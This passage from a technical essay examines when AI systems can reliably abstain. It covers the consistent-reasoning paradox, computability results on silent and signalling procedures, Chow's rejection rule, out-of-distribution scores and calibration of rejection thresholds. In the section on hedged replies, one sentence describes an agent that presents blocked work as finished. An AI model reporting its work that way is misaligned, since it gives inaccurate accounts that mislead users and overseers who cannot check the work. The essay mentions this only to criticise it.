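Searching for mathematical proofs works the same way. The provable formulas of predicate logic form a semi-decidable class, because a computer can try all possible proofs in order of length, but Church and Turing showed that the class is not decidable. An AI that looks for proofs can satisfy the clause if it passes each attempt to a reliable proof checker and returns only those that the checker accepts. It doesn't need to test in advance whether a formula has a proof, and bad guesses only waste time, however bad they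 are.

An AI that is trustworthy in this sense may still not satisfy the clause. Bastounis and colleagues assume that every description an AI receives is valid, meaning that the program prints closer and closer approximations to one number. Outside that assumption, their trustworthy AI may return anything. To satisfy the clause, it must also give a non-answer whenever a description is invalid, and no procedure can do this and still answer all the valid questions with unequal rates. This is impossible because a program could print 1/2 for as long as some other program keeps running, and then alternate between 0 and 1 if the other program halts. Its description is valid only if the other program never halts, and the class of programs that never halt is not semi-decidable.

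### How far the paradox reaches

Bastounis and colleagues introduce consistent reasoning with two wordings of the question of whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. Their theorem does not apply to this question, because anyone can compare two written whole numbers digit by digit. An AI could answer such questions correctly in every wording it understands. The difficulty arises only when the wording may include an arbitrary program, which people give to coding assistants but rarely to doctors.

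They also tried versions of the treatment problem on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude, which answered one version correctly and another wrongly. These are ordinary errors by 2024 models, and later models may not make them. The trials do not test the theorem, because the failures it describes come from questions that contain the AI's own code.

Other writers have questioned how widely the results apply. The LessWrong post *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations* questions whether they apply beyond mathematical or computational problems. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports training and testing language models to abstain, and cites the paradox in support. But he does not apply the theorem directly to current models, because he does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense. He also distinguishes the formal "I don't know" function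 from practical methods, such as withholding an answer when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Such a method may be useful, but its errors have to be measured, and no theorem guarantees that it is never wrong.

Hansen (2026), who helped formulate the paradox, now calls the "I don't know" function an "indeterminacy function". In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, he claimed that no modern chatbot computes one and that superintelligence will be unachievable without it. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because under the 2024 definitions only an AI that is never wrong has such a function, so any chatbot that sometimes answers wrongly lacks one. The second claim requires a superintelligence never to be wrong, a much higher standard than being better than people.

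### Inputs of limited length

A more basic objection is that real systems accept inputs only up to some maximum length. Every problem class is then finite, and so decidable. A procedure can store each member of the class with its correct answer and look up each input in that list. This procedure is an effective method that satisfies the clause and always halts.

The list is usually too long to write down. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, is one of more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Decidability guarantees only that a correct list exists, not that anyone can find it. For example, a correct list exists of all the programs under a thousand characters that never halt, but no general method can produce such lists for every length.

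The limit on length removes the barrier because Opposite contains all of T and is therefore longer than T. If T accepts only inputs shorter than its own code, Opposite is too long to be an input. A complete table of answers always meets this condition, since it is far longer than any input it covers.

Bastounis and colleagues have two replies. One is that human-level intelligence cannot have a maximum input length. They imagine someone who has to name the last digit of a string such as 00…01, shown in a window with a scrollbar. A person could do this for a string of any length, so an AI with a fixed limit would eventually fail where a person succeeds. This is true of the example, where the person can scroll straight to the end, but few long questions can be answered that way. Reading two trillion characters from beginning to end at 1,500 characters a minute would take more than two thousand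 years.

Their other reply is to calculate how long the failure sentences are. For any AI that always answers, they show how to write K different questions in basic arithmetic that it gets wrong, each with a length of at most

length of the AI's code + log₁₀ K + 3,300 characters,

if the programs are in the language MATLAB. A trillion such questions therefore need only 3,312 characters more than the AI's code. Anyone with enough storage for the AI has enough for one of these questions. They add that only the code that handles basic arithmetic counts, which they expect to be a tiny part of the whole.

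This reply works against an AI that accepts inputs longer than its own code, but large neural networks generally don't. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters, stores each in two bytes, and accepts a million tokens, or roughly four million characters. Its parameters take up two trillion bytes, about 500,000 times the longest input it can read. With ten billion parameters, the ratio would still be about 5,000. A neural network also doesn't keep its arithmetic in a small separate file, unless it passes such questions to a calculator. Bastounis and colleagues note that an AI may also fail on much shorter questions, which is surely true, but their bound doesn't show which ones.

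The objection does not apply to a result that uses time limits. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider whether a program halts within T steps, which is decidable by running the program for T steps. For an AI that may abstain but is never wrong, they write a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will halt within T steps. The program halts only if the AI answers that it won't.

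If the AI answered well before step T that the program won't halt in time, the program would halt in time and the answer would be wrong. The AI therefore has to abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps, even if T is a trillion. Yet a person who assumes that the AI is never wrong can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt in time. The program halts only after the AI answers that it won't halt in time, and the AI gives that answer only when it is true.

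Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an AI cannot be accurate, trusted and at the level of human reasoning all at once. Their definition of human-level reasoning is strict, since an AI fails it if a person can provably answer even one question that the AI cannot. They acknowledge that such an AI could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also extend a version of the argument that has no time limit to other questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. These limits therefore affect an AI that reviews code more than one that examines photographs.

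An AI that can call itself can be forced into a wrong answer even if its inputs are short. Panigrahy and Sharan remark that such calls may be plausible for general-purpose systems. For example, a coding assistant might be asked to predict the output of a short script. The script sends its own text to the assistant over the internet, asks for the same prediction, and prints the opposite. If the assistant answers the same way both times, it is wrong whatever it predicts. A stored table of answers would not help, because the correct answer depends on what the assistant replies. Abstaining helps, as long as the script prints something fixed when it receives no prediction.

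### Missing information

Most learned systems face a different obstacle, which is that their problem class isn't fully specified. Suppose a model receives black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, of which there are 2⁹, or 512, and a specialist has marked 500 of them as inside or outside the problem class. Each of the remaining 12 could be either, so 2¹², or 4,096, different classes fit the specialist's labels. Each of these classes is decidable with a simple lookup table, but the builder can't satisfy the clause without knowing which class is the right one.

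The skin-disease model has the same problem on a far larger scale. Its builder has photographs of five diseases and perhaps some of tattoos, and has to guess where the boundary between them lies. Unlimited computing power would not supply the missing labels. Some procedures meet a weaker requirement than the clause by being correct on almost all inputs. Statistical guarantees are also available if the builder can assume something about where future inputs come from.

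In other cases the input lacks the necessary information, as when EyeArt receives a retinal photograph without the patient's history. No class of photographs, decidable or not, then corresponds to the patients the program is intended for. Adding the history to the input makes the class of intended inputs decidable.

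## Choosing between silence, a signal and an occasional wrong answer

When a problem class is semi-decidable but not decidable, a method that answers every problem in the class and never answers outside it must run forever on some inputs outside the class. A builder who needs a procedure that always halts must therefore give up some correct answers or accept some wrong ones.

### The dispute over silence

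Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argue in their book *Plural Logic* that silence is not good enough. Peter Smith, who sets out their argument on his website Logic Matters, disagrees. The example they discuss concerns the theorems of first-order logic, another name for predicate logic. Suppose that every formula has a number, and consider two functions of these numbers:

- g has the value 1 for theorems and 0 for everything else.
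- h has the value 1 for theorems and no value for anything else.

No procedure computes g, because the set of theorems is not decidable. But it is semi-decidable, so h is computable by the usual convention. A procedure can search for a proof and print 1 if it finds one. If no proof exists, the search never ends, which is acceptable because h has no value in that case.

Oliver and Smiley reply that there can't be an algorithm for h, for the same reason there can't be one for g. Anyone who could find out whether h has a value would know whether the formula is a theorem. They call the search a "partial algorithm", since a person who asks for the value of h may wait forever without learning that there is none. They hold that "if the function has no value, an adequate algorithm should always say so". They conclude that the supposedly easy half of Church's thesis, the claim that every function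 in the formally defined class is effectively calculable, is false.

Smith distinguishes conventional algorithms, which give the value where there is one and otherwise give no output, from algorithms that also report "undefined". He agrees that h has only the conventional kind, but denies that Church's thesis was ever about the other kind. Oliver and Smiley accuse authors such as Hamilton of confusing a partial algorithm with an algorithm for a partial function. Smith answers that the accusation would be fair only if those authors assumed that a genuine algorithm always stops.

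He supports this with a passage by the philosopher Hao Wang, who reports Kurt Gödel's view that the intuitive notion does not require a mechanical procedure to always terminate or succeed. Wang adds that, without this requirement, the notion means the same to classical mathematicians and to intuitionists, who accept that something exists only if they can construct it. Both groups can agree on whether instructions are exact, but they may disagree on what it takes to prove that the instructions always terminate.

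Smith is right about the word, and the definitions by Enderton and Kleene support him. But Oliver and Smiley describe what many users need. A mathematician deciding whether to look for a proof or a counterexample learns nothing from a search that is still running after a week.

Their standard also requires more than a non-answer. A report that h has no value for a formula means that the formula is not a theorem, which is the same information g would have given the user. "No answer found" is a much weaker report, and a procedure can always give it.

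### What a time limit loses

The simplest way to get that weaker report is to stop the search after a fixed time and print "no answer found". Suppose someone runs the search for theorems on ten formulas. Six are theorems, and the search finds five of them after 1, 2, 5, 20 and 90 seconds and the sixth after 3 hours. The other four are not theorems, so the search would never end on them.

| Time limit | Theorems found | Theorems missed | Non-theorems with "no answer found" | Total running time |
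|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 3 | 4 | 78 seconds |
| 100 seconds | 5 | 1 | 4 | About 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 6 | 0 | 4 | About 19 hours |

Any of these limits guarantees that the search halts, but the search misses correct answers it would have found after the limit. A longer limit recovers some of them, but the search uses most of the extra time on formulas that have no answer to find.

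The four-hour limit happens to separate the theorems from the rest, but the user can't know this. For any finite collection of formulas, some limit is long enough, but no procedure can calculate a sufficient limit for every formula. If one could, anyone could decide whether a formula is a theorem by waiting that long. The message after four hours must therefore remain "no answer found", as with the giving-up parameter of Bastounis and colleagues.

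The share of answers lost to a step limit depends on how running times are distributed. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, count an algorithm as typically fast if the share of inputs that take at least t steps falls off as a power of t. Suppose this share is at most 10/√t for inputs of a certain length. A limit of a million steps then loses at most 1% of the answers. Lowering this maximum to 0.1% requires a limit of a hundred million steps, a hundred times as many.

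### Four ways to be right almost everywhere

*Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs* (Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch, 2018) compares procedures that fail on a negligible share of inputs. The inputs are the natural numbers, and every number has a correct answer, so a procedure that gives no answer always misses a correct one. This isn't true of h, because some of its inputs have no correct answer.

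The density of a set of numbers is the share of the numbers below n that belong to it, in the limit as n grows. A set is negligible if its density is 0, and a set of density 1 contains almost every number.

For example, if all computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can ask of each number m whether it equals 2ⁿ for some program n that halts. For 7 the answer is "no", because 7 isn't a power of 2. For 8, which is 2³, the answer depends on whether program 3 halts. No procedure can answer every question of this kind, but the hard ones are rare, since only ten of the numbers below 1,000 are powers of 2, and twenty of those below a million.

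Each of the four notions requires correct answers on a set of density 1. They differ in what a procedure may do on the remaining inputs:

| Notion | Permitted on the remaining inputs | A suitable procedure for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic computability | Silence | Print "no" unless m is a power of 2, and otherwise run forever |
| Coarse computability | Wrong answers | Always print "no" |
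| Dense computability | Silence and wrong answers | Either of the above |
| Effective dense computability | An explicit signal | Print "no" unless m is a power of 2, and otherwise print "don't know" |

Similar things happen with problems that people study. In the Post correspondence problem, each domino in a set has one word on top and another below, and the task is to decide whether some row of these dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same text on top and below. No procedure can do this for every set. But the first domino of a successful row must have one word that begins with the other, so a set with no such domino has no solution. Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, explain that a program can look for such a domino, print "no" if there is none, and otherwise give no answer. The program is never wrong, and with up to 20 dominoes and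 words of up to 20 letters, it gives no answer for at most 0.08% of sets. The check always halts, so the program could print "don't know" instead of giving no answer.

This success is little evidence that the procedure works on the sets that interest people. A random set of dominoes has no solution for an obvious reason, which anyone who brings a set to a computer has probably ruled out. Albert Meyer faced this difficulty in the 1970s when he asked what fraction of first-order sentences a procedure can correctly classify as valid or invalid. As Astor and colleagues recount, he hoped that theorem provers could handle a reasonable fraction of the "interesting" sentences, but he dropped that word to make the question precise. A builder who reports coverage on randomly chosen inputs also measures something precise in place of performance on the inputs that interest people.

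### How the four notions are related

Effective dense computability implies both generic and coarse computability. A programmer can replace "don't know" with an endless loop, which gives a procedure that sometimes gives no answer but is never wrong, or with "no", which gives a procedure that always answers and is rarely wrong. Generic and coarse computability each imply dense computability, which permits both missing and wrong answers. The reverse implications all fail, and neither generic nor coarse computability implies the other.

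*Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density* (Jockusch and Schupp, 2010) proves this independence by constructing a set for each direction. In both cases, the question is whether a given number belongs to the set.

One of these sets is generically but not coarsely computable. Its construction reserves a fixed share of the numbers for making each program fail: the odd numbers for one program, the doubles of odd numbers for the next, and so on. For the program assigned to the odd numbers, the construction picks a limit and runs the program on every odd number up to it. Meanwhile, it adds odd numbers beyond the limit to the set, one at a time. If the program answers for all the odd numbers up to the limit, the construction decides each undecided one so that the program's answer is wrong. It then picks a new limit, high enough that at least half of the odd numbers below it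 are still undecided, and repeats.

For infinitely many limits, a program that always answers is therefore wrong about at least half of the odd numbers up to that limit, or about a quarter of all numbers, so its errors never become negligible. A silent procedure can instead carry out the construction itself and wait until it decides the number in question, so it never gives a wrong answer. Because the construction waits for programs to answer, the silent procedure waits forever for the numbers below a limit that some program never finishes. But there are only finitely many of these for each program, and together they have density 0.

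### Guessing well without knowing when

The other set is coarsely but not generically computable. Jockusch and Schupp adapt a construction by the logician Emil Post. They assign numbers, starting from 0, to the programs that print lists of numbers. For each program e, they put the first number it prints that is greater than e² into the set, if it ever prints one.

Members of this set are rare. Only programs 0 to 99 can contribute a number below 10,000 (100²), so at most 100 of those numbers, or 1%, belong to it. Below a million, the share is at most 0.1%. A procedure that always prints "no" is therefore right for almost every number.

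A program can run any never-wrong procedure on all numbers in parallel and list those for which it answers "no". This program has some number e. If the list were infinite, it would include numbers greater than e², and the construction would put the first of them into the set, so the procedure's "no" for that number would be wrong. A never-wrong procedure can therefore answer "no" for only finitely many numbers. It may answer "yes" for every member of the set, but the members have density 0, so it answers a negligible share of the questions.

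For this set, the guesses are right on almost all inputs, but no procedure can select even a small positive share of inputs on which it is certain to be right. A selector that permits no errors would therefore remove nearly every answer.

Guessing can also be no better than tossing a coin. In *Asymptotic Density and the Coarse Computability Bound*, Hirschfeldt, Jockusch and colleagues (2015) take any undecidable yes-or-no question about n and repeat its answer across the block of numbers from n! up to (n + 1)!. Each block is far longer than all the earlier ones combined. If a procedure were right about more than half of all numbers in the long run, a majority vote within each block would recover all but finitely many of the original answers, which is impossible because the question is undecidable. A procedure that was never wrong and answered any positive share of numbers would reach almost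 every block, and one answer from a block would be enough to recover the original. The best possible share of correct answers is therefore one half with guessing and zero without error.

Hirschfeldt and colleagues also prove that the share of inputs a procedure can answer without error is never greater than the share it can guess correctly. According to the 2016 survey by Jockusch and Schupp, Greg Igusa showed that any two shares satisfying this constraint are the exact limits for some set. A problem on which guessing can be right 99% of the time might therefore allow error-free answers for 99% of inputs, for half of them, or for none.

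These sets are artificial and, unlike the inputs of real systems, infinite. The results still show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee safe coverage. They also show that accuracy can mean little when one answer is nearly always right. For example, a test that tells every patient they don't have a rare disease is right for almost all of them. Jockusch and Schupp say that coarse computability has no practical value as a source of algorithms.

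### Replacing silence with a signal

The difference between silence and a signal is much smaller. Astor and colleagues show that a signalling procedure can replace any silent procedure that is never wrong, with an arbitrarily small loss in the share of inputs answered. The key step comes from *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (Downey, Jockusch and Schupp, 2013).

Suppose the silent procedure answers 95% of numbers in the long run, and the builder accepts 94%. Then from some point on, say for every n from 10,000 upwards, at least 94% of the numbers below n eventually receive an answer. For a number k of at least 100, the new procedure runs the silent one on all numbers below k² in parallel. It continues until, for every n from 10,000 to k², at least 94% of the numbers below n have answers. This is certain to happen eventually. If k has its answer by then, the new procedure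 prints it. Otherwise it prints "don't know", as it does for every number below 100.

The new procedure loses little. For example, let n = 1,000,000. At some moment, 94% of the numbers below a million have answers. For every k from 1,000 upwards, the new procedure waits at least until that moment, because k² is at least a million. It therefore prints all the answers available at that moment, except perhaps those for numbers below 1,000, which make up 0.1% of the million. So at least 93.9% of the numbers below a million get an answer. In general, the deduction is 1/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

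The new procedure works like a time limit, except that it stops waiting for an input when enough other inputs have finished. This makes it slow, since for k = 1,000 it has to follow up to a million computations. The builder also has to know that the figures 94% and 10,000 are right. If the silent procedure answers only 90% of numbers, the new one can wait forever for the missing 4% and never answer.

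The builder can make the loss as small as they like, but can't always make it zero. Jockusch and Schupp's 2010 paper describes a set of density 1 on which a silent procedure can answer almost everywhere without ever being wrong, but no signalling procedure can. The construction again reserves numbers for each program, and holds back a block of them while it adds later ones to the set. If the program answers "yes" for a number in the block, the construction leaves that number out permanently, which makes the answer wrong. If the program finishes the block without a "yes", the construction adds the whole block and holds back a larger one. The program then fails to recognize at least half of its reserved numbers up to that point, and this happens infinitely often. The silent procedure answers "yes" whenever a number enters the set.

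Downey and colleagues point out that the method for 94% fails at 100% because the builder would need a starting point for 99%, another for 99.9%, and so on, and there may be no way to calculate these starting points. If there is, the signalling procedure can match the silent one in the limit.

Astor and colleagues use the same method on procedures that may be both silent and wrong. Printing "0" in place of "don't know" gives a procedure that always answers, and the builder can make the resulting drop in the share of correct answers as small as they like. Allowing silence therefore adds almost nothing, whether or not wrong answers are also allowed. It mainly saves the builder from deciding when the procedure should stop. Forbidding wrong answers can leave a procedure unable to answer at all, so a builder should first decide whether to allow them.

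### The same choice when time is short

Average-case complexity, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs, makes the same distinction for procedures that must finish quickly. *Average-Case Complexity* defines an errorless heuristic algorithm as one that outputs either the correct answer or a failure symbol, and outputs the symbol with at most a chosen probability when inputs come from a stated distribution. One can be made by stopping a reliable but sometimes slow algorithm at a time limit and outputting the failure symbol. An error-prone algorithm may instead give wrong answers, with at most the same probability. Replacing the failure symbol with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless algorithm into an error-prone one. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) studies whether error-prone algorithms can be turned into errorless ones,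 which was then an open question for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The difference between errorless and error-prone algorithms affects the foundations of cryptography. *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) examines a problem about how far a string can be compressed. This problem is hard on average for errorless algorithms if and only if some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomized algorithm, whereas it is hard on average for error-prone algorithms if and only if a form of one-way function exists. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Researchers still treat the two kinds of algorithm separately. For example, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves one of its results about compressing strings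 once for each kind.

### Which AI outputs are non-answers

A selective classifier can signal that it is abstaining, but it also gives some wrong answers, and nothing guarantees that their share is negligible. Its builder still has to choose what the signal looks like, because the clause forbids returning a result "as if it were an answer", and whether an output looks like an answer depends on the person or program that receives it.

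Suppose the skin-disease model receives a photograph of a tattoo. Its output may go to a doctor who has read the manual, to a patient who hasn't, or to a program that copies results into medical records.

| Output for the tattoo | Doctor | Patient | Records program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reject symbol | Non-answer | Non-answer if the wording is plain | Non-answer if the program has a separate value for it |
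| "Melanoma or psoriasis" | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| "Possibly melanoma, but this is uncertain" | Weak answer | Probably an answer | Answer if the program keeps only the disease name |
| Hand-over to a specialist, with no label | Non-answer | Non-answer | Non-answer if the case stays open |

A reject symbol is the closest match to the "don't know" of effective dense computability. It works for a human reader as long as it can't be confused with a diagnosis. "Negative for all conditions" would fail, and so might a blank space on a form where doctors leave a blank for healthy patients. Silence can also be an answer. If a program only raises an alarm for suspicious photographs, its silence means "not suspicious".

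Software can also turn a reject symbol back into an answer. *Partial functions and undefined terms* describes IMPS, a system for formal mathematics in which an expression with an undefined part is itself undefined, but a statement about an undefined value is false. If a records program followed the rule for statements, "the diagnosis is melanoma" would be false for the tattoo, and also for a blurred photograph of a real melanoma. If the screen showed "no melanoma" whenever that statement was false, the doctor would see a diagnosis that the model had not made.

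A set of possible labels helps with an easier problem, a photograph that could show more than one of the five diseases. For an ambiguous photograph of a melanoma, "melanoma or psoriasis" is correct and may be useful. For the tattoo, the same answer is wrong because it implies that one of the two is present. Listing all five diseases doesn't solve this, because a doctor may take the full list to mean that the model couldn't narrow down the diagnosis, but would still conclude that the patient has one of the five. The set satisfies the clause only if it can include "none of these" and the reader knows that the full list, including that option, rules nothing out.

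Hedged replies are the hardest to classify. "I can't assess this photograph" is a reject symbol in words, and it works for anyone who reads it. "Possibly melanoma" names a disease. A doctor may treat it as a reason to look again, while a frightened patient may remember only the disease. "Melanoma, 40%" answers a question about probability, and the answer is wrong if the photograph shows a tattoo. A builder who wants a hedge to count as a non-answer should leave out the disease name. An agent that presents blocked work as finished makes the opposite mistake, and it violates the requirement not to answer outside the domain for every reader who can't check the work.

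A hand-over satisfies the clause if the specialist receives the photograph without a diagnosis. If the model's best guess appears beside the photograph, the specialist may take it for an answer, although the model has formally abstained. The diagnosis the patient eventually gets doesn't break the clause, because it comes from the specialist. The patient should be able to tell who made the diagnosis, particularly if it appears on the same screen as the model's results.

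## Setting and testing a rejection threshold

The builder of a selector must choose how to score inputs and what threshold to apply, then measure how often the system answers inputs it should reject. For simplicity, an outside input here means one that none of the model's labels correctly describes, such as a tattoo, though a different definition of the domain would exclude different inputs.

### Chow's rule

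In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if one of its labels is always right. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, giving that label as the answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, while rejecting costs c. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p is no more than c, so the classifier should answer only if

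p ≥ 1 − c.

If c = 0.1, the clinic considers one wrong diagnosis as bad as ten referrals to a specialist, and the skin-disease model should answer only when p is at least 0.9. Suppose the probability of melanoma is 0.95 for one photograph and 0.85 for another. The expected loss from answering is 0.05 for the first and 0.15 for the second, compared with 0.1 for a referral. The model should therefore answer the first and refer the second, even though "melanoma" would probably be right for both.

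*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule so that the cost may vary between inputs. A referral, for example, might cost more where the nearest specialist is far away. The builder also doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and c = 0.2, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8, because the decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96.

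A network's stated probability can be used as p only if it is calibrated, a condition that Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) attach to the rule in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the photographs to which it gives a top probability of 0.9. Many networks are overconfident. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. On 1,000 images kept out of training, the network's average top probability was 0.981, but its accuracy was 92.4%. A builder who used these probabilities uncorrected in Chow's rule would let the network answer too often.

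### Inputs with no correct label

The skin-disease model's five probabilities add up to 1 for every photograph, even one of a tattoo. Each is therefore the probability of a disease assuming that the photograph shows one of the five, and the model gives no probability that this assumption is true.

Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of showing a sixth disease, a 19% chance of showing melanoma and a 1% chance of showing psoriasis. A five-disease model, even if perfectly calibrated, leaves out the sixth disease and gives melanoma a probability of 0.19/0.20, or 0.95. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.1, the model answers "melanoma", which has an 81% chance of being wrong. A photograph with a 95% chance of melanoma, a 5% chance of psoriasis and no chance of a sixth disease also gets 0.95, so no threshold on the top probability can accept one photograph and reject the other.

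*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the known labels are all equally probable. If the labels are five diseases, the top probability is 0.2 whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 99%, so any threshold on it accepts all such inputs or rejects them all. Better training on the five diseases can't fix this, because the stated probabilities are already correct.

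### The main scores

A network first computes a raw number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^(zₖ) by the sum of the exponentials over all labels. The highest softmax probability is the usual starting point for a selector.

The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, usually with a minus sign in front. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two labels, logits of 10 and 7 give the same top probability as logits of 3 and 0, about 0.95. The logarithm is about 10.05 in the first case and 3.05 in the second, so an energy threshold can separate them. This helps when unfamiliar inputs produce low logits for every label.

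Distance scores use the network's features. The common Mahalanobis score is the smallest value, over all classes k, of

(h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

where h is the list of features for the input, μₖ is the average for class k in training, and Σ describes how the training features vary together. The score gives less weight to differences in directions where training features vary a lot. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from foreign images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection made detection worse on others, so a builder can't choose them without knowing what will arrive.

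Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting weights, called an ensemble, and reject inputs on which they disagree. This works only if the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in their training ensures that they will.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for three of these scores on one network trained on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of outside images each score accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images.

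| Score | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Textures | OpenImage-O (mixed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 43 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| Energy | 31 | 46 | 38 | 38 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74 | 43 | 72 | 63 |

The distance score was the best of the three on textures but by far the worst on the other two collections. The energy score was the best on average, but even it accepted more than a third of the outside images.

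A score that detects outside inputs well may detect ordinary mistakes poorly, and vice versa. Gogulapati tested how well several scores separated a network's errors from its correct answers on CIFAR-10, without any outside images. The top softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.923, and a simple distance score had 0.822. Combining top probability, entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) and distance gave 0.881, worse than top probability alone. The experiment used one network and one training run, and more refined distance scores might do better.

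### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind, can become more confident as inputs become stranger. The units of a ReLU network leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with 0. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

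If we multiply an input by a growing number α, the scaled input stays in the same region once α is large enough. Suppose the logit for melanoma then rises by 0.3 for each unit of α and the logit for psoriasis by 0.1, so the gap grows by 0.2 per unit. With only these two labels, a gap of 2 gives melanoma a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 0.9999. The probability approaches 1 as α grows. This happens in almost every direction unless two labels have identical rates in the region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

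A threshold on the top probability can't catch these inputs. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only raises the α at which the same thing happens. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks give nearly equal probabilities to all labels far from their training data. They trained ReLU networks to give all labels equal probability on noise images added to the training data, which lowered confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections.

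Later work made the problem less severe. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) showed that confidence far from the data has a limit below 1 when just the last layer's weights are treated as uncertain. But that limit may still be close to 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain why for networks with two labels in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The network's output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio approaches a constant. They add a term whose variance grows as α³, which makes the ratio shrink roughly as 1/√α, so the probabilities of the two labels become equal.

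*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves, using a theory of very wide networks, that a single layer normalisation (a rescaling step) keeps outputs bounded however far the input is from the training data. The gap between logits therefore cannot grow without limit, but a gap of 10 is enough for near certainty. None of these results helps much with a sixth skin disease, because its photographs closely resemble the training data.

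### The best rule when both kinds of mistake count

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for a mixture of inside and outside inputs. Suppose a share π of inputs are outside. Rejecting an inside input costs c, answering an outside input costs k, and rejecting an outside input costs nothing. The density ratio g(x) is the density of outside inputs at x divided by the density of inside inputs there. The system should answer when

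(1 − p) + k × π/(1 − π) × g(x) ≤ c.

To derive this, let w be the probability that x is inside. Answering has an expected loss of w(1 − p) + (1 − w)k, and rejecting has an expected loss of wc. Dividing both by w gives the rule, because the odds that x is outside, (1 − w)/w, equal π/(1 − π) × g(x). If no inputs are outside, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's.

Suppose c = 0.1, k = 1 and 2% of inputs are outside the domain, so π/(1 − π) is about 0.0204. The system should answer for a photograph with p = 0.95 only if g is at most about 2.45. Even if p = 1, it should abstain when g exceeds 4.9. If answering an outside input is penalized five times as heavily, these limits fall to 0.49 and 0.98.

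Narasimhan and colleagues reach the same kind of rule by limiting the share of inputs that the system may reject. Because builders rarely know g in practice, Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the rule. One combines existing scores for errors and for outside inputs, and needs only inside data. The other also learns from a sample that mixes inside and outside inputs.

Franc and colleagues recommend keeping the two scores, the density ratio and the uncertainty about the label, separate until the builder chooses how to weight them. In a test on synthetic data, they required a selector to accept at least 70% of inputs inside the domain and at most 20% of those outside it. Using only the density ratio, the selector had an error rate of 15.7% on the inside inputs it accepted. Combining the two scores reduced the error rate to 13.3%. A selector using only the uncertainty about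 the label could not meet the requirement.

### Calibrating a threshold on held-out data

Builders often set a limit on selective risk instead of assigning a penalty to errors. They run the model on a calibration set of labelled examples that it has not trained on, and look for a threshold that keeps selective risk within the limit.

The obvious method is to pick the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the limit. This tends to select a threshold at which the sample happened to contain few errors. Zhou and Wang tested the method in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), using synthetic data with 200 calibration examples and a limit of 5%. On new data, the error rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

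A safer method computes an upper bound on the true error rate for each threshold. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would still leave a small, chosen probability of seeing as few errors as the calibration set showed. The builder tries many thresholds, and the bound for any of them could be too low by chance, so the builder divides the permitted probability of failure among them.

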